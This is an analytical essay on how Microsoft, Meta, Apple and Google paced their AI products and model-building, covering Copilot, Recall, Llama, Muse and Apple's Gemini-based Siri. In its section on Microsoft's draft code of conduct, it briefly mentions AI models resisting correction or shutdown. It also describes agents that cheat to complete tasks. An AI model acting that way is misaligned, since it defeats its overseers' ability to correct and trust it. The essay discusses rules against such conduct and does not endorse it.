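Microsoft gained very little of the search market. The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he overhyped Bing chat for search* (2023) reported that Bing's share had not risen by autumn 2023. Testifying in the Google antitrust case, Nadella attributed his February optimism to "exuberance" and spoke of going from 3% to perhaps 3.5%. He had a reason to be modest, because evidence that Bing was about to overtake Google would have undermined the government's claim that nobody could compete. But Statcounter's outside estimate, based on visits to websites, was similar, with Bing at about 4% in 2025.

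Microsoft gives a more positive account. Nadella told investors in July 2026 that Bing and the Edge browser had gained share for five straight years, but he didn't say how much. Those gains would also have begun before Bing Chat existed.

The attack affected Google, though less than Nadella had hoped. M.G. Siegler, a technology writer and investor, argues in *Bing When You're Winning* that it was ChatGPT that eventually made Google react. Google declared its code red two months before the Bing event, which supports his view. Bing's influence is easier to see in smaller matters, such as the timing of Google's Bard announcement and the alarm over Samsung's contract.

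### Adding Copilot to Office

In November 2023 Microsoft renamed Bing Chat to Copilot, the name it already used for its Office assistant. It had announced that assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, on 16 March, two days after Google said it would add similar features to Gmail and Google Docs. The timing looks competitive, but Microsoft took much longer to release the assistant than it had with Bing Chat. It started with about 20 customers, expanded to several hundred, and began selling it to large companies on 1 November for $30 per user per month.

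The slower pace is consistent with Microsoft being careful with its most profitable product. A Bing user who gets a strange answer can go back to Google, but a bank whose assistant shows confidential salaries to the wrong employee may cancel a large contract. Microsoft was short of AI chips that year, which would have slowed a wide release anyway.

Copilot posed little danger to Office revenue because Microsoft sold it on top of the existing subscription, so customers who bought it paid more and kept Word, Excel and Outlook. At this stage Microsoft could respond to rivals without hurting sales of its own products, a much easier position than Google's in search.

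### Recall and Windows

Microsoft was less careful with Windows. In May 2024 it announced Recall, a feature that would save an image of the screen every few seconds on a new line of laptops and let owners search everything they had seen. Security researchers who tried early versions found that Recall kept the text it extracted from these images in an unencrypted database, so any malicious program running on the laptop could copy months of messages, passwords and bank details.

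On 7 June Microsoft said it would encrypt the data and leave Recall off unless the owner turned it on. Six days later it removed the feature from the laptops' launch, which was less than a week away. After further delays, volunteers began testing it in November, and Microsoft made it generally available in April 2025.

Seventeen days before Microsoft announced Recall, Nadella sent all staff a memo telling them to put security first when it conflicted with another priority, including new features. Microsoft had just received a harsh government report about a Chinese break-in to its email systems. Recall shows that a general instruction may have little effect once a product has a launch date.

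Recall is also a poor example of franchise defence. Microsoft wanted to give people a reason to buy new Windows laptops, and Apple's laptops were strong competition, but no major rival was about to launch anything like Recall. Microsoft hurried out a risky product without facing an obvious threat. The ten-month delay that followed doesn't show much internal caution, because it came after outsiders had published the faults. Still, Microsoft held Recall back even though this left the new laptops without their most heavily advertised feature.

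### When an agent replaces a subscriber

The threat to Office became more serious in early 2026. At the end of January Anthropic released add-ons that let its Claude Cowork agent handle legal, sales and financial work. Software shares fell sharply the next week, and Fortune put the loss at $1 trillion in one headline. Investors feared that companies would need subscriptions for fewer employees if agents did more of the work.

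Suppose a company pays Microsoft $40 a month for each of its 1,000 employees. If agents then allow the company to manage with 700 employees, Microsoft loses $12,000 a month. It can recover that revenue by selling a $30 Copilot subscription to 400 of the remaining employees, but it would earn less profit because Copilot uses more computing than Word. If the company gets its agents from Anthropic, Microsoft may recover nothing.

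Seat numbers haven't fallen so far. Microsoft (2026) reported in July that paid business seats for Microsoft 365 had grown 6% in a year. In October growth was 5%, according to Microsoft's *Q1 FY2027 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). Hood attributed some of the weakness to poor sales work. Most of the new seats were for small companies and for frontline workers such as shop staff, who usually have cheaper subscriptions. Overall growth could therefore hide cuts among the office workers whom agents are most likely to replace, though Microsoft published nothing that shows such cuts.

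Companies have adopted Copilot quickly from a low base.

| Date in 2026 | What Microsoft reported about Microsoft 365 Copilot |
|---|---|
| January | 15 million paid seats |
| July | More than 30 million paid seats |
| October | Daily users up nearly 50% in a quarter; no new total for seats |

Microsoft's 15 million paid Copilot seats in January were about 3% of its 450 million business subscribers, as Foley (2026) reported in *Microsoft Claims 15 Million Paid M365 Copilot Seats*. By July the share was probably 6% or 7%. At the original price of $30 a month, 30 million seats would bring in $10.8 billion a year, about a tenth of Office revenue, though large customers usually get discounts. In October Nadella didn't say whether all the daily users had paid seats. When an analyst asked for the Copilot number, Hood confirmed the company had not disclosed it.

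Microsoft has also started charging for some work by the amount of computing an agent uses, in addition to charging per employee. This protects Microsoft if agents replace people, provided the agents are Microsoft's. It released its own office agent, also called Cowork, to all business customers in June 2026 and began charging for its use in July. The change has worked well on GitHub, Microsoft's service for programmers, where revenue from the coding assistant grew more than 60% in the quarter when usage charges began. Hood expects slower progress outside coding. In the spring, she told an analyst that bookings might become less predictable for a while, according to Barchart.

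Outsiders will find it harder to track how Office is doing. In September Microsoft began reporting Office and its Azure cloud as one division, Agents and Infra, which had a 53% operating margin in its first quarter. Microsoft no longer discloses Office's separate margin, which was 60% in the last full year. The new division reflects how Microsoft now sells the products, but fast growth in Azure could hide a decline in Office.

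Windows revenue from PC makers fell 27% in the same quarter. Hood gave several reasons, including weak demand for PCs, unsold stock and the comparison with a year when many people had replaced old Windows 10 machines, but she didn't mention agents.

Microsoft's investments partly offset the threat to Office. It owns about 27% of OpenAI, and in the June quarter it recorded a $3.2 billion gain on its stake in Anthropic, whose agent had frightened software investors. It also sells both companies' models to its own customers. If people do their office work through Claude, Microsoft gets back part of what Office loses, so it has somewhat less reason to hurry.

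### Models of its own

For years, Microsoft's contract with OpenAI limited how fast it could train its own models. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*, report that the contract barred Microsoft from pursuing artificial general intelligence (AI as capable as a person at most mental work) and capped the computing it could use to train a model. Microsoft's small role in frontier training during this period is therefore poor evidence of caution.

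A new agreement removed the limits in autumn 2025. That November, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, formed a team to build what he calls humanist superintelligence, meaning very capable AI that stays under human control. CRN's *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* quotes Nadella telling investors a week earlier that Microsoft had to pay for its own models because they would set it apart in the long run. By July 2026 the company had announced more than a dozen models under the MAI name, including its first reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before it answers.

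Microsoft has used these models mainly to cut costs and reduce its dependence on suppliers. Nadella said one of them matched OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on the most common tasks in Excel at a much lower cost, and that another cut the cost of AI chips in PowerPoint by up to 84%. These are a seller's figures for tasks it chose. He also stressed that Microsoft's system could swap any model for another, so no supplier could put it in the position that Microsoft once put IBM in. Microsoft has given up its exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology and keeps a non-exclusive one until 2032, as The Next Web reports in *Nadella feared Microsoft would become ‘the next IBM.’*

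In October 2026 Nadella set a target of matching the leading models within three to six months of their release, at a fraction of the training cost. For Office, a cheap model that is good enough for most documents may be more useful than the strongest one, and Microsoft can rent a stronger model for the rest. Defending its existing products has so far made Microsoft quick to add AI to them but content to let other companies train models with new capabilities first. Its largest contribution to frontier training was the money and computing power it gave OpenAI.

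### The draft code of conduct

Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (2026), a 37-page draft that the company published for comment on 14 September, is the best evidence that Microsoft's pace might depend on something other than competition. The draft requires the company's models never to resist correction or shutdown and to communicate in ways people can understand. According to Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026), a model that breaks the rules has failed, even if it completes the task.

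Under rules like these, an agent that gives up when the only way forward breaks a rule will finish less work than one that cheats, and customers may notice. Suleyman had accepted that trade-off in general terms the year before. Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, quotes him as saying that accelerating at all costs would be "a crazy suicide mission". But he told Goldman and Kahn the same week that Microsoft should go "as fast as possible" within the limits of safety.

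Microsoft's AI code of conduct covers only its in-house models (Gibson, 2026, *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*). Copilot also uses models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which follow their makers' rules. According to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026), the code is meant to guide development from 2027, so it can't explain any launch so far.

Microsoft also sells control over agents through Agent 365, a service that lets companies monitor and restrict their agents. It had more than 50 million agents registered by October. A company that trusts Microsoft's agents to obey is more likely to let them into its email and accounts. The code therefore serves both safety and the defence of Office, and it would make commercial sense even to an executive who cared only about revenue.

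They will conflict if one of Microsoft's models fails a safety test while a rival's agent is taking Office customers. The nearest precedent involves the Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft had agreed to a review before release in that case too, but it went ahead with the tests in India without one.

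## Why did Meta build frontier models while Apple bought one in?

Meta and Apple own two of the world's most valuable franchises, but they made opposite choices about AI. Meta trains its own frontier models and expects to spend at least $135 billion in 2026, much of it on chips and data centres. Apple built its new assistant on models from Google. The main reason seems to be that Apple can buy a model and still control its relationship with customers, while Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, thinks Meta can't. Apple also turned to Google partly because it had tried and failed to build a better assistant itself.

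### What a chatbot could take from Meta

Meta makes money by showing people ads while they use its apps. If someone who spends 50 minutes a day on Instagram starts spending 10 of those minutes talking to ChatGPT instead, Meta can show them about a fifth fewer ads, even though they still open Instagram every day.

Competitors can now take much of that time from Meta more easily than they used to. Meta's evidence in a US antitrust case showed that Americans spent only 17% of their time on Facebook, and 7% of their time on Instagram, looking at posts from friends. They spent most of the rest watching videos from strangers, chosen by Meta's software. A competitor can offer similar videos, including ones made by AI, more easily than it can offer posts from a user's friends. OpenAI launched Sora, an app for AI-generated videos, in September 2025, a few days after Meta started its own feed of them.

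WhatsApp is exposed in a different way because it earns money partly by charging businesses to exchange messages with customers, and an outside assistant could handle those conversations elsewhere. OpenAI said more than 50 million people had used ChatGPT inside WhatsApp by late 2025. Meta then changed its terms to ban general-purpose chatbots from WhatsApp's business service from January 2026, which left its own assistant, Meta AI, without its main competitors there. A ban like this protects WhatsApp's business without Meta having to improve its models. Meta said the chatbots had strained a system meant for customer service. The European Commission and Italy's competition authority opened investigations.

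Meta's business shows no sign of damage so far. Meta (2026) reported that revenue rose 26% to $64.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Users, the number of ads shown and the price of each ad all increased, according to MediaPost's *Meta Q3* (2026). AI has probably helped, because better models choose more engaging videos and better-targeted ads. So if Meta is defending its apps, it is defending them against future harm.

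### The lesson of the iPhone

Most people use Meta's apps on phones whose operating systems belong to Apple or Google. *Zuckerberg spent years building on Apple's terms* (Wallace, 2026) describes years of friction over this dependence. In 2013 Facebook began updating its Android app outside Google's store, and Google banned the practice. In 2019 Apple shut down a Facebook app that paid people, including teenagers, up to $20 a month for access to data on their phones.

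The most expensive dispute began in 2021, when Apple let iPhone owners stop apps from tracking them. Until then, Meta could often tell a shoe company that someone who saw its ad on Facebook had later bought the shoes in another app. When people refused tracking, Meta had much less proof that its ads worked, and advertisers had less reason to pay for them. Although Meta lost no users, it estimated that the change would cost it about $10 billion in 2022, when its revenue was about $117 billion.

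In a July 2024 letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, Zuckerberg wrote that building services within Apple's limits had been one of his formative experiences, and he complained about Apple's fees, rules and blocked features. He argued that Meta therefore needed to be sure that no competitor with a closed AI system could restrict what it built. This argument is clearly about protecting Meta's existing products, although Zuckerberg also had an interest in presenting Meta as a victim of Apple while regulators were examining both companies.

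The letter explains why Meta wouldn't want to depend on OpenAI or Google for a model, but having its own model doesn't free Meta from Apple. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) reports that Meta's Muse assistant became the most popular free app on Apple's App Store after its launch in September 2026, with 2.5 million downloads in about two weeks. Apple could still decide what Muse was allowed to do on an iPhone. Meta's smart glasses are a more direct attempt to escape that control.

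### Why give a model away?

Meta announced LLaMA, its first widely used language model, in February 2023 and offered it to approved researchers. Someone leaked it online within about a week. In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2 with open weights, publishing the numbers the model had learned in training so anyone could download and run it. Companies could use it commercially for free unless their products had more than 700 million monthly users. Apple and Google were above that limit and would have had to ask Meta for a licence.

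A free model can protect Meta's advertising business because Meta needs AI but doesn't have to make its money from it. Suppose AI features would raise the profit from Meta's apps from 100 to 120. If only one outside company has a good enough model, that company can charge Meta nearly 20. If Meta has a slightly weaker model that would raise profit to 117, the outside company can charge no more than 3.

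That limit on the price holds whether or not Meta publishes its model, so the example explains why Meta would build one but not why it would give one away. In his letter, Zuckerberg argued that if Meta were the only company using Llama, nobody else would develop tools for it or adapt their chips to it, and it would fall behind, whereas giving it away would attract that work. A good free model also limits what OpenAI and Google can charge everyone else, which leaves them with less money to build products that compete with Instagram. Zuckerberg didn't make this argument, but sceptics did. The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI’s ‘open source’ evangelist* (2024) reported their view that Meta had come late to AI and wanted to open up the field.

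Meta gave up little by releasing Llama for free in 2024. Zuckerberg pointed out that Meta's business wasn't selling access to models, so this didn't reduce its revenue the way giving away models would have reduced OpenAI's. He also expected competitors to stay close enough that publishing any one model wouldn't give away a large advantage.

Meta used the same models in its own apps. In April 2024 it put Meta AI, which ran on Llama 3, into the search bars of Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. By May 2025 the assistant had a billion monthly users. That figure is weak evidence that people preferred it to ChatGPT, because more than three billion people already used Meta's apps and many would have tapped it out of curiosity or by accident. But it does show how easily Meta could reach people once it had a usable model.

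Meta also had many of the chips it needed because of an earlier threat from TikTok. Zuckerberg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2024 that Meta had fallen behind TikTok in recommending short videos because it lacked computing power. When he ordered chips in 2022 to catch up, he doubled the order so that Meta would have enough for the next change. Before ChatGPT existed, then, Meta had ordered some of the chips that trained Llama in response to a threat to Instagram.

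### From Llama 4 to a new laboratory

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open-weight model that outperformed Llama on multi-step reasoning. This threatened Llama's position as the standard free model more than it threatened Facebook. According to The Information, Meta postponed Llama 4 at least twice, partly because the model did badly on reasoning and mathematics.

Meta released two Llama 4 models on Saturday 5 April 2025. When someone asked why it had chosen a weekend, Zuckerberg replied that this was when Llama 4 was ready. Meta advertised that one of the models, Maverick, had come second on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. But Meta had submitted an experimental version of Maverick, tuned for conversation, that differed from the public one. LMArena said Meta hadn't followed its policy as intended.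 When LMArena tested the public version, it came 32nd.

Some people also accused Meta of training Llama 4 on the questions in standard tests, but Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led the work, denied it. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the results had been "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different versions of the model for different tests. LeCun had not led the Llama 4 team and had left Meta after disagreeing with its direction, but he had been in a good position to hear what happened. The dispute suggests that Meta felt pressure to look competitive. The complaints were about quality and honesty, so they don't show that Meta ignored a warning about danger.

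Zuckerberg started looking for advice that month. Witman reports that Zuckerberg called Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data. Two days after they talked, Wang sent him a memo that recommended a small group of exceptional researchers. Zuckerberg said Meta was "not happy with the trajectory" of Llama 4 and was prepared to start again. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI and put Wang in charge of a new organization, Meta Superintelligence Labs. It offered some researchers pay packages of more than $100 million. Meta's older research group lost influence.

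Meta also considered using another company's models. The Information reported in August 2025 that leaders of Meta's new laboratory had discussed using Google's or OpenAI's models in Meta AI until Meta's own improved. Meta therefore seems to have been willing to use an outside model only temporarily.

### Spending before the results

In September 2025 Zuckerberg said on the *Access* podcast that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that he thought building too slowly was the greater risk. If superintelligence arrived in three years and Meta had planned for it to take five, he said, the company would be badly placed for what he considered the most important technology.

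His reasoning compares two mistakes. Let q be the chance that the technology arrives early, L the amount Meta loses if that happens and it isn't ready, and C the amount it wastes if it builds too soon. Building early is worthwhile when

qL > (1 − q)C, or q > C/(C + L).

If C is $200 billion and L is $800 billion (the figure for L is invented for illustration), Meta should build early when q is above 20%. If Meta could recover half the money by using the data centres for ads or renting them out, the threshold would fall to about 11%. The argument is reasonable up to a point, but a large enough L would justify almost any budget. It also counts only Meta's losses. Because much of L depends on rivals being ready first, the argument favours racing them.

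Meta made its largest commitments before it could judge the new models. On the podcast Cheeky Pint (2026), in *Muse Wonder*, Zuckerberg recalled that at the end of 2025 Meta was excited about its progress but that "we haven't seen the models yet." He gave an offhand estimate of $100 billion or $200 billion for the amount under discussion. He asked Wang whether it was going to work. Witman reports that Susan Li, Meta's finance chief, took Wang aside several times to tell him that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms."

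Research judgment still played a part, since Zuckerberg was relying on his chief AI officer's confidence that the models would become capable. But Meta couldn't wait for test results, because data centres take so long to build.

The laboratory's first results were modest. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark*, from April 2026, presented its first model, which could work with images and use other software. Unlike the main Llama models, it didn't come with open weights. Meta repeatedly postponed developer access, according to Tangermann's *Mark Zuckerberg’s Pivot to AI Is Blowing Up in His Face Spectacularly* (2026). An improved version followed in July, but models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still beat it at most tasks. Meta raised the low end of its spending forecast that month, and its shares fell by more than 11% in five days.

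Tangermann wrote that Meta was practically absent from the frontier race. That changed on 12 October, when Meta launched Muse Wonder and a stronger version called Muse Wonder Full. Fried (2026) reported in *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic* that both matched or beat the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic in Meta's published tests. Zuckerberg called Muse Wonder Meta's first frontier model, which implies that Llama never quite was one. In November Meta added a small model for tasks that agents repeat all day. According to Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026), it costs about a third as much as Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 for the same score.

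| Meta's spending and cash | Amount |
|---|---|
| Capital expenditure, 2025 | $72.2bn |
| Capital expenditure, third quarter of 2026 | $34.9bn |
| Capital expenditure, 2026 forecast | $135bn–$145bn |
| Free cash flow, third quarter of 2025 | $10.6bn |
| Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 | −$2.1bn |

The 2026 figures come from Gerut (2026), in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*. She reports that Meta will also move money from its virtual-reality business to AI and create a new class of stock. This time the shares rose more than 5% in after-hours trading. Not all the spending is for frontier models, because Meta also uses its data centres to choose posts and ads.

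### Is Meta still only defending its apps?

Meta has moved away from the position Zuckerberg took in 2024 and now sells developers access to its models. In September 2026 Meta (2026) announced a new division to help businesses use AI, and Wallace reports that Zuckerberg has confirmed plans for a cloud business. Meta wouldn't need any of these if it only wanted to avoid depending on OpenAI, but they could help pay for its data centres. Zuckerberg said a one-gigawatt data centre costs $50 billion to $60 billion to build and about $15 billion a year to run.

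Once Meta sells its models, it gives up more revenue by releasing them for free. Stratechery's *An Interview with Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg* (2025) had already discussed a related problem, that chips serving outside developers can't serve Meta's own apps at the same time. Meta still released a new open-weight model in August 2026 and promised more, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026). Wang said in October that Meta was still committed to open source, but he didn't promise to publish Muse Wonder. Meta seems to be deciding model by model whether it gains more from wide use or from sales.

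Meta's assistant could also hurt its advertising. Wang said his Muse agent regularly finds and buys unusual teas from farms in Taiwan and Japan. An agent that compares teas for its owner doesn't need Instagram ads to choose one. Meta might charge the seller a commission instead, but it would be giving up a business it knows how to run for an unfamiliar one. The preemption motive would explain why Meta is building the assistant anyway, because a competitor's shopping agent would take away the same advertising and leave Meta with no commission. Zuckerberg was more optimistic, telling Cheeky Pint that superintelligence would help Meta run the company better and build new products, and that training its own models let it concentrate on skills a personal assistant needs, such as understanding video.

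### What Apple promised in 2024

On 10 June 2024 Apple announced Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for its phones, tablets and computers. It could rewrite text, summarize notifications and make pictures. Small models on the device would handle most tasks, and larger ones would run on Apple's own servers, which Apple designed so that even its staff couldn't read people's data. Apple's voice assistant, Siri, could pass questions beyond those models to ChatGPT if the user agreed.

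The most ambitious part of Apple Intelligence was a new Siri. Apple showed it finding personal information across apps, such as when someone's mother's flight would land, and acting on what it found. In a September ad for the new Siri, the actor Bella Ramsey asked it for the name of a man from a meeting months earlier. Apple sold the iPhone 16 as built for Apple Intelligence, although the first features didn't arrive until late October.

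The notification summaries soon got news stories wrong. In December 2024 one of them made it look as if the BBC had reported that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing an American insurance executive, had shot himself, which he had not. Another gave the winner of a darts championship before the final was played. The BBC complained, and Apple suspended summaries for news apps in January 2025. It restored them later that year with a warning that they might be wrong.

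On 7 March 2025 Apple postponed the new Siri, saying the features were taking longer than it had thought and that it expected to release them in the coming year. It withdrew the Ramsey advertisement, and customers sued it for advertising features that didn't exist.

Apple looked like a threatened incumbent in 2024 when it hurried to promise a product after competitors had released theirs, and used the promise to sell phones. But it did not hurry to train a frontier model, and it gave up an advertised feature when the results were poor, even though its competitors were far ahead.

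### Did Apple choose not to build its own?

Craig Federighi, who runs Apple's software engineering, said in interviews in June 2025 that the first version of the new Siri was real but not reliable enough to release, so Apple had moved to a different design. Bloomberg had reported in March that Robby Walker, a Siri director, called the delay ugly and embarrassing and told his staff the features worked properly only between two-thirds and 80% of the time.

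Failing a third of the time is a serious fault in a product that acts on personal data. If Siri gives a made-up flight time, someone may be left waiting at the airport, and if it sends a private message to the wrong person, the message can't be taken back. Apple's decision to delay therefore looks like sound research judgment, but it doesn't show that Apple wanted to be slow.

The Information described a deeper problem within the company. It reported in April 2025 that members of the Siri team had never seen working versions of some of the abilities Apple had shown the previous June. It also described conflict between the AI group and Federighi's software group, and changes of mind about whether to use small models, one large model or both. Henderson and Clark would have recognized the difficulty. Siri had depended on separate pieces of software for separate requests, and Apple had to replace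 that arrangement with a model that handled everything. (These accounts rely on unnamed employees, some of whom had reasons to blame another team.)

But Apple's managers had also chosen not to spend much. According to the New York Times, John Giannandrea, then the head of AI, asked in early 2023 for more chips to train models. Apple had about 50,000, many of them more than five years old. Tim Cook, the chief executive, approved doubling the chip budget, but Luca Maestri, the finance chief, cut the increase by more than half. Apple's total capital expenditure in the fiscal year to September 2025 was about $12.7 billion, less than a fifth of Meta's in calendar 2025.

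Apple's decision to save money on chips in 2023 helped leave it unable to train the model it needed in 2025. The chip shortage also made it harder to keep researchers who could get more computing power elsewhere. In July 2025 Ruoming Pang, who led the team that trained Apple's main models, left for Meta. Bloomberg reported that Meta had offered him more than $200 million over several years.

According to Bloomberg, Cook told employees at a meeting in August 2025 that Apple "must do this," referring to AI, and would make the necessary investment. He also said that Apple had rarely been first, since there were personal computers before the Mac and smartphones before the iPhone. That may be true, and it may encourage a team that has missed its deadline, but it doesn't show that Apple had planned to be late this time.

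### Renting from Google

On 12 January 2026 Apple and Google announced a multiyear agreement for Apple to base its next models on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology. Apple said it had evaluated the alternatives and found Google's technology the most capable. Neither company gave a price, but Bloomberg had reported two months earlier that Apple was planning to pay about $1 billion a year.

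Apple presented the result, Siri AI, in June 2026 as part of iOS 27, its new phone software. It took longer than expected to arrive (Christoffel, 2026, *Apple explains why Siri’s major iOS 27 overhaul took so long*). *Gemini-Powered Siri* (Pritchard, 2026) reports that Siri AI runs on five models that Apple built from Gemini, and that Apple doesn't offer it in the European Union.

Apple has been careful to distinguish this from putting Google's assistant on the iPhone. MacDailyNews' *New Apple Foundation Models contain 'none' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026) quotes Federighi as saying that "the amount of Google Assistant we use is none". Apple runs the new models on its devices and on servers that use its own privacy system, so it depends on Google for the underlying technology but keeps control of the product, the customer's data and the release timing. Gulf News' *Apple bets on AI again*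 described the arrangement as outsourcing important iPhone features, which is also fair.

The delay has hurt Apple's iPhone business little so far. iPhone revenue rose 21% in fiscal 2026, from $209.6 billion the year before. Most of those sales came before the new Siri was available, so it is hard to argue that people were leaving the iPhone because of the old one. We don't know how many phones Apple would have sold with a better assistant.

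Apple can also profit from models that other companies give away. In October 2026, Apple and Meta, often opponents, worked together to run a large Muse model on two Mac Studio computers (Rijo, 2026, *Apple and Meta team up to run Meta's 816B Muse model*). Because the model runs on the customer's own machines, Meta doesn't see what people ask it. The arrangement gives people another way to use Meta's model and a reason to buy two expensive Apple computers.

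### Why Apple didn't race

Apple's case shows that a threat to a firm's franchise isn't enough by itself to make it race to build frontier models, unless the iPhone wasn't really threatened. The company had more money than almost any other, and the iPhone brought in over half its revenue. Yet Apple hurriedly promised an AI product, then took two years to deliver one based on someone else's model.

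That exception is plausible. People use ChatGPT on iPhones, so its success gives them no immediate reason to buy a different phone. A rival to the iPhone would have to be something people carry or wear, with a good battery, a camera and preferably their friends' messages. Meta sells smart glasses, and in 2025 OpenAI bought a hardware company founded by Jony Ive, Apple's former design chief. Eddy Cue of Apple testified the same year that people might not need an iPhone in ten years. In the earlier worked example, an incumbent that thinks its rival is unlikely to launch soon does best to wait. If this explains Apple's behaviour, Apple should hurry, probably by spending much more on its own models, once such devices start to win over iPhone owners.

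Apple could also rent a capable model on good terms, because Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all had one, which limited what any of them could charge. Google also had reason to stay close to Apple, since it already paid to be the default search engine on Apple's devices. Meta could rent a model too, but Google competes with it for advertisers and OpenAI competes with it for people's time. Either could have raised the price or kept its best features for itself. If cheap supply is the main reason Apple rents, Apple will probably stay out of frontier training even when the iPhone is struggling, and start only if its suppliers raise their prices sharply or stop selling it their best models. If it kept renting after that, it may become the next IBM, as Nadella feared Microsoft would.

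Apple's promises about privacy and quality may have made launching early riskier. Meta's users expect it to collect data and try things out, whereas Apple can charge more partly because people trust it not to. Running models on a phone or on specially protected servers is also harder than sending everything to an ordinary data centre. This explanation fits the delay in 2025, but not Apple's decisions to ship unreliable news summaries and advertise a Siri that didn't work. If it is correct, Apple will still be late with agents that read messages and spend money, no matter how good its rented model is or how strong the competition.

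The three explanations predict different responses to the same events over the next few years.

| Main reason Apple didn't race | If AI devices take many iPhone customers | If suppliers withhold their best models |
|---|---|---|
| The threat to phones was slow | Apple hurries and probably trains frontier models | Apple changes little while iPhone sales hold up |
| Apple could rent a model | Apple rents a better model and releases it faster | Apple starts training frontier models |
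| Early launches cost Apple more | Apple still releases personal agents late | Apple accepts weaker features and keeps its standards |

The option to rent a model best explains why Apple didn't train a frontier model. Of the three factors, only renting would let Apple respond to a serious threat without training one. The threat was slow to develop, so Apple could tolerate a two-year delay. Apple's standards explain why it postponed Siri instead of releasing it with a label like the one Google put on Bard, but they have less to do with who trains the model.

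The comparison has limits, because Meta and Apple differ in more than the products they defend. Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so he could keep spending in July 2026 while the share price fell. Apple's chief executive has no such control. Meta also had a large AI research group and many chips before ChatGPT. A more cautious chief executive facing the same threat to Instagram might have signed a contract with Google and spent a tenth as much.

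## Inside these firms, who sets the pace: researchers or product managers?

Chief executives set the pace at Google and Meta, and since 2023 both companies have tied their researchers more closely to their products. Researchers still decide much of how to train a model, and they can hold one back when it does badly in tests. They have less say over how many chips they get, how soon the public gets a finished model and how quickly it spreads through Search or Instagram.

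Researchers are sometimes less cautious than managers. The engineers who built LaMDA wanted to release it years before Google's managers did. So who can start, delay or stop each step matters more than whether the person in charge is a scientist.

### How Google tied its laboratories to its products

Until April 2023 Google had two main AI laboratories, Google Brain in California and DeepMind in London, which it had bought in 2014. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind's founders had spent years asking for more legal independence, but Google had ended the talks. A month after Bard opened to the public, Pichai merged the two laboratories into Google DeepMind under Demis Hassabis, a DeepMind co-founder. Google made Jeff Dean its chief scientist, and his first big task was to lead work on the models that became Gemini. Research on subjects such as algorithms, privacy and quantum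 computing stayed in a separate division.

Google Brain and DeepMind trained competing models before they merged. The merger gave one researcher, Demis Hassabis, control of the models that Google's products would depend on. But he also had to deliver models that the rest of Google was waiting for, which DeepMind had rarely had to do.

In October 2024 the team that makes the Gemini app moved into DeepMind as well. Google said in *The AI opportunity* that this would get new models into the app faster and help with post-training, the stage at which developers shape how a trained model answers. Hassabis may have wanted the move himself. Constantin (2026), in *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it*, reports that he demanded and won more control after an embarrassment with Gemini's image generator that February. The generator had drawn racially diverse Nazi-era soldiers,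 and Google didn't restore the feature until August, according to Quartz.

Pichai took a more direct part in June 2025, when he gave Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, the additional title of chief AI architect and the job of bringing models into products faster. Kavukcuoglu reported to Pichai in the new job and to Hassabis in the old one, according to Reuters. In a memo quoted by Semafor, Pichai wrote that Google had to make sure its products were "evolving just as quickly as our models". He apparently thought that Google was training models faster than its product teams could use them.

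A year later, Gemini 3.5 Pro missed its June launch target, according to Nolan (2026) in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*. In August, Hassabis gave up daily control of DeepMind to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Kavukcuoglu took over model development, frontier research and the Gemini app (9to5Google, 2026), and he now answers only to Pichai.

Employees told Fortune (2026) that the leadership change at Google DeepMind shifted power back to Google's headquarters in Mountain View. Google denied that the change had anything to do with Gemini's results, and Constantin cites a Semafor report that Hassabis had been handing over his duties for a year. In their messages to staff, reported in Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026), Pichai says "we have to accelerate all this work", while Hassabis stresses getting the next steps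 right for humanity.

Kavukcuoglu is a researcher, not a product manager. He has spent 13 years at DeepMind, where he started the deep learning team. He runs Google's models, but he also runs an app with a billion users and reports only to the executive who answers to investors for Search. Dean left Google in the same week to start a research company. He told The New York Times that working outside a public company would leave room for decisions that weren't purely in its financial interest. Dean had a reason to promote his new company, in which Alphabet is an investor, but he had also watched Google make such decisions for 27 years.

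### Longer hours and fewer papers

Sergey Brin held no executive title in February 2025, but he and Larry Page together controlled a majority of Alphabet's votes. In a memo to Gemini staff that month, obtained by The New York Times, he recommended coming to the office at least every weekday and called 60 hours a week the sweet spot for productivity. He wrote that competition had accelerated immensely and that the final race to artificial general intelligence had begun.

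The memo didn't change Google's official rule of three days a week in the office, but it is good evidence of racing because Brin justified asking for more work by saying that rivals were moving faster. He addressed the people who train the models as well as those who build the app, so the pressure wasn't only about launch dates. According to The Verge, he also complained that filters overran Google's products and that the company couldn't keep building "nanny products". Some of those filters exist for safety, although others block harmless questions. Brin was working to motivate staff again in 2026, according to Reuters' *Inside The Google Executive Moves That Led To its Big AI Reshuffle* (2026).

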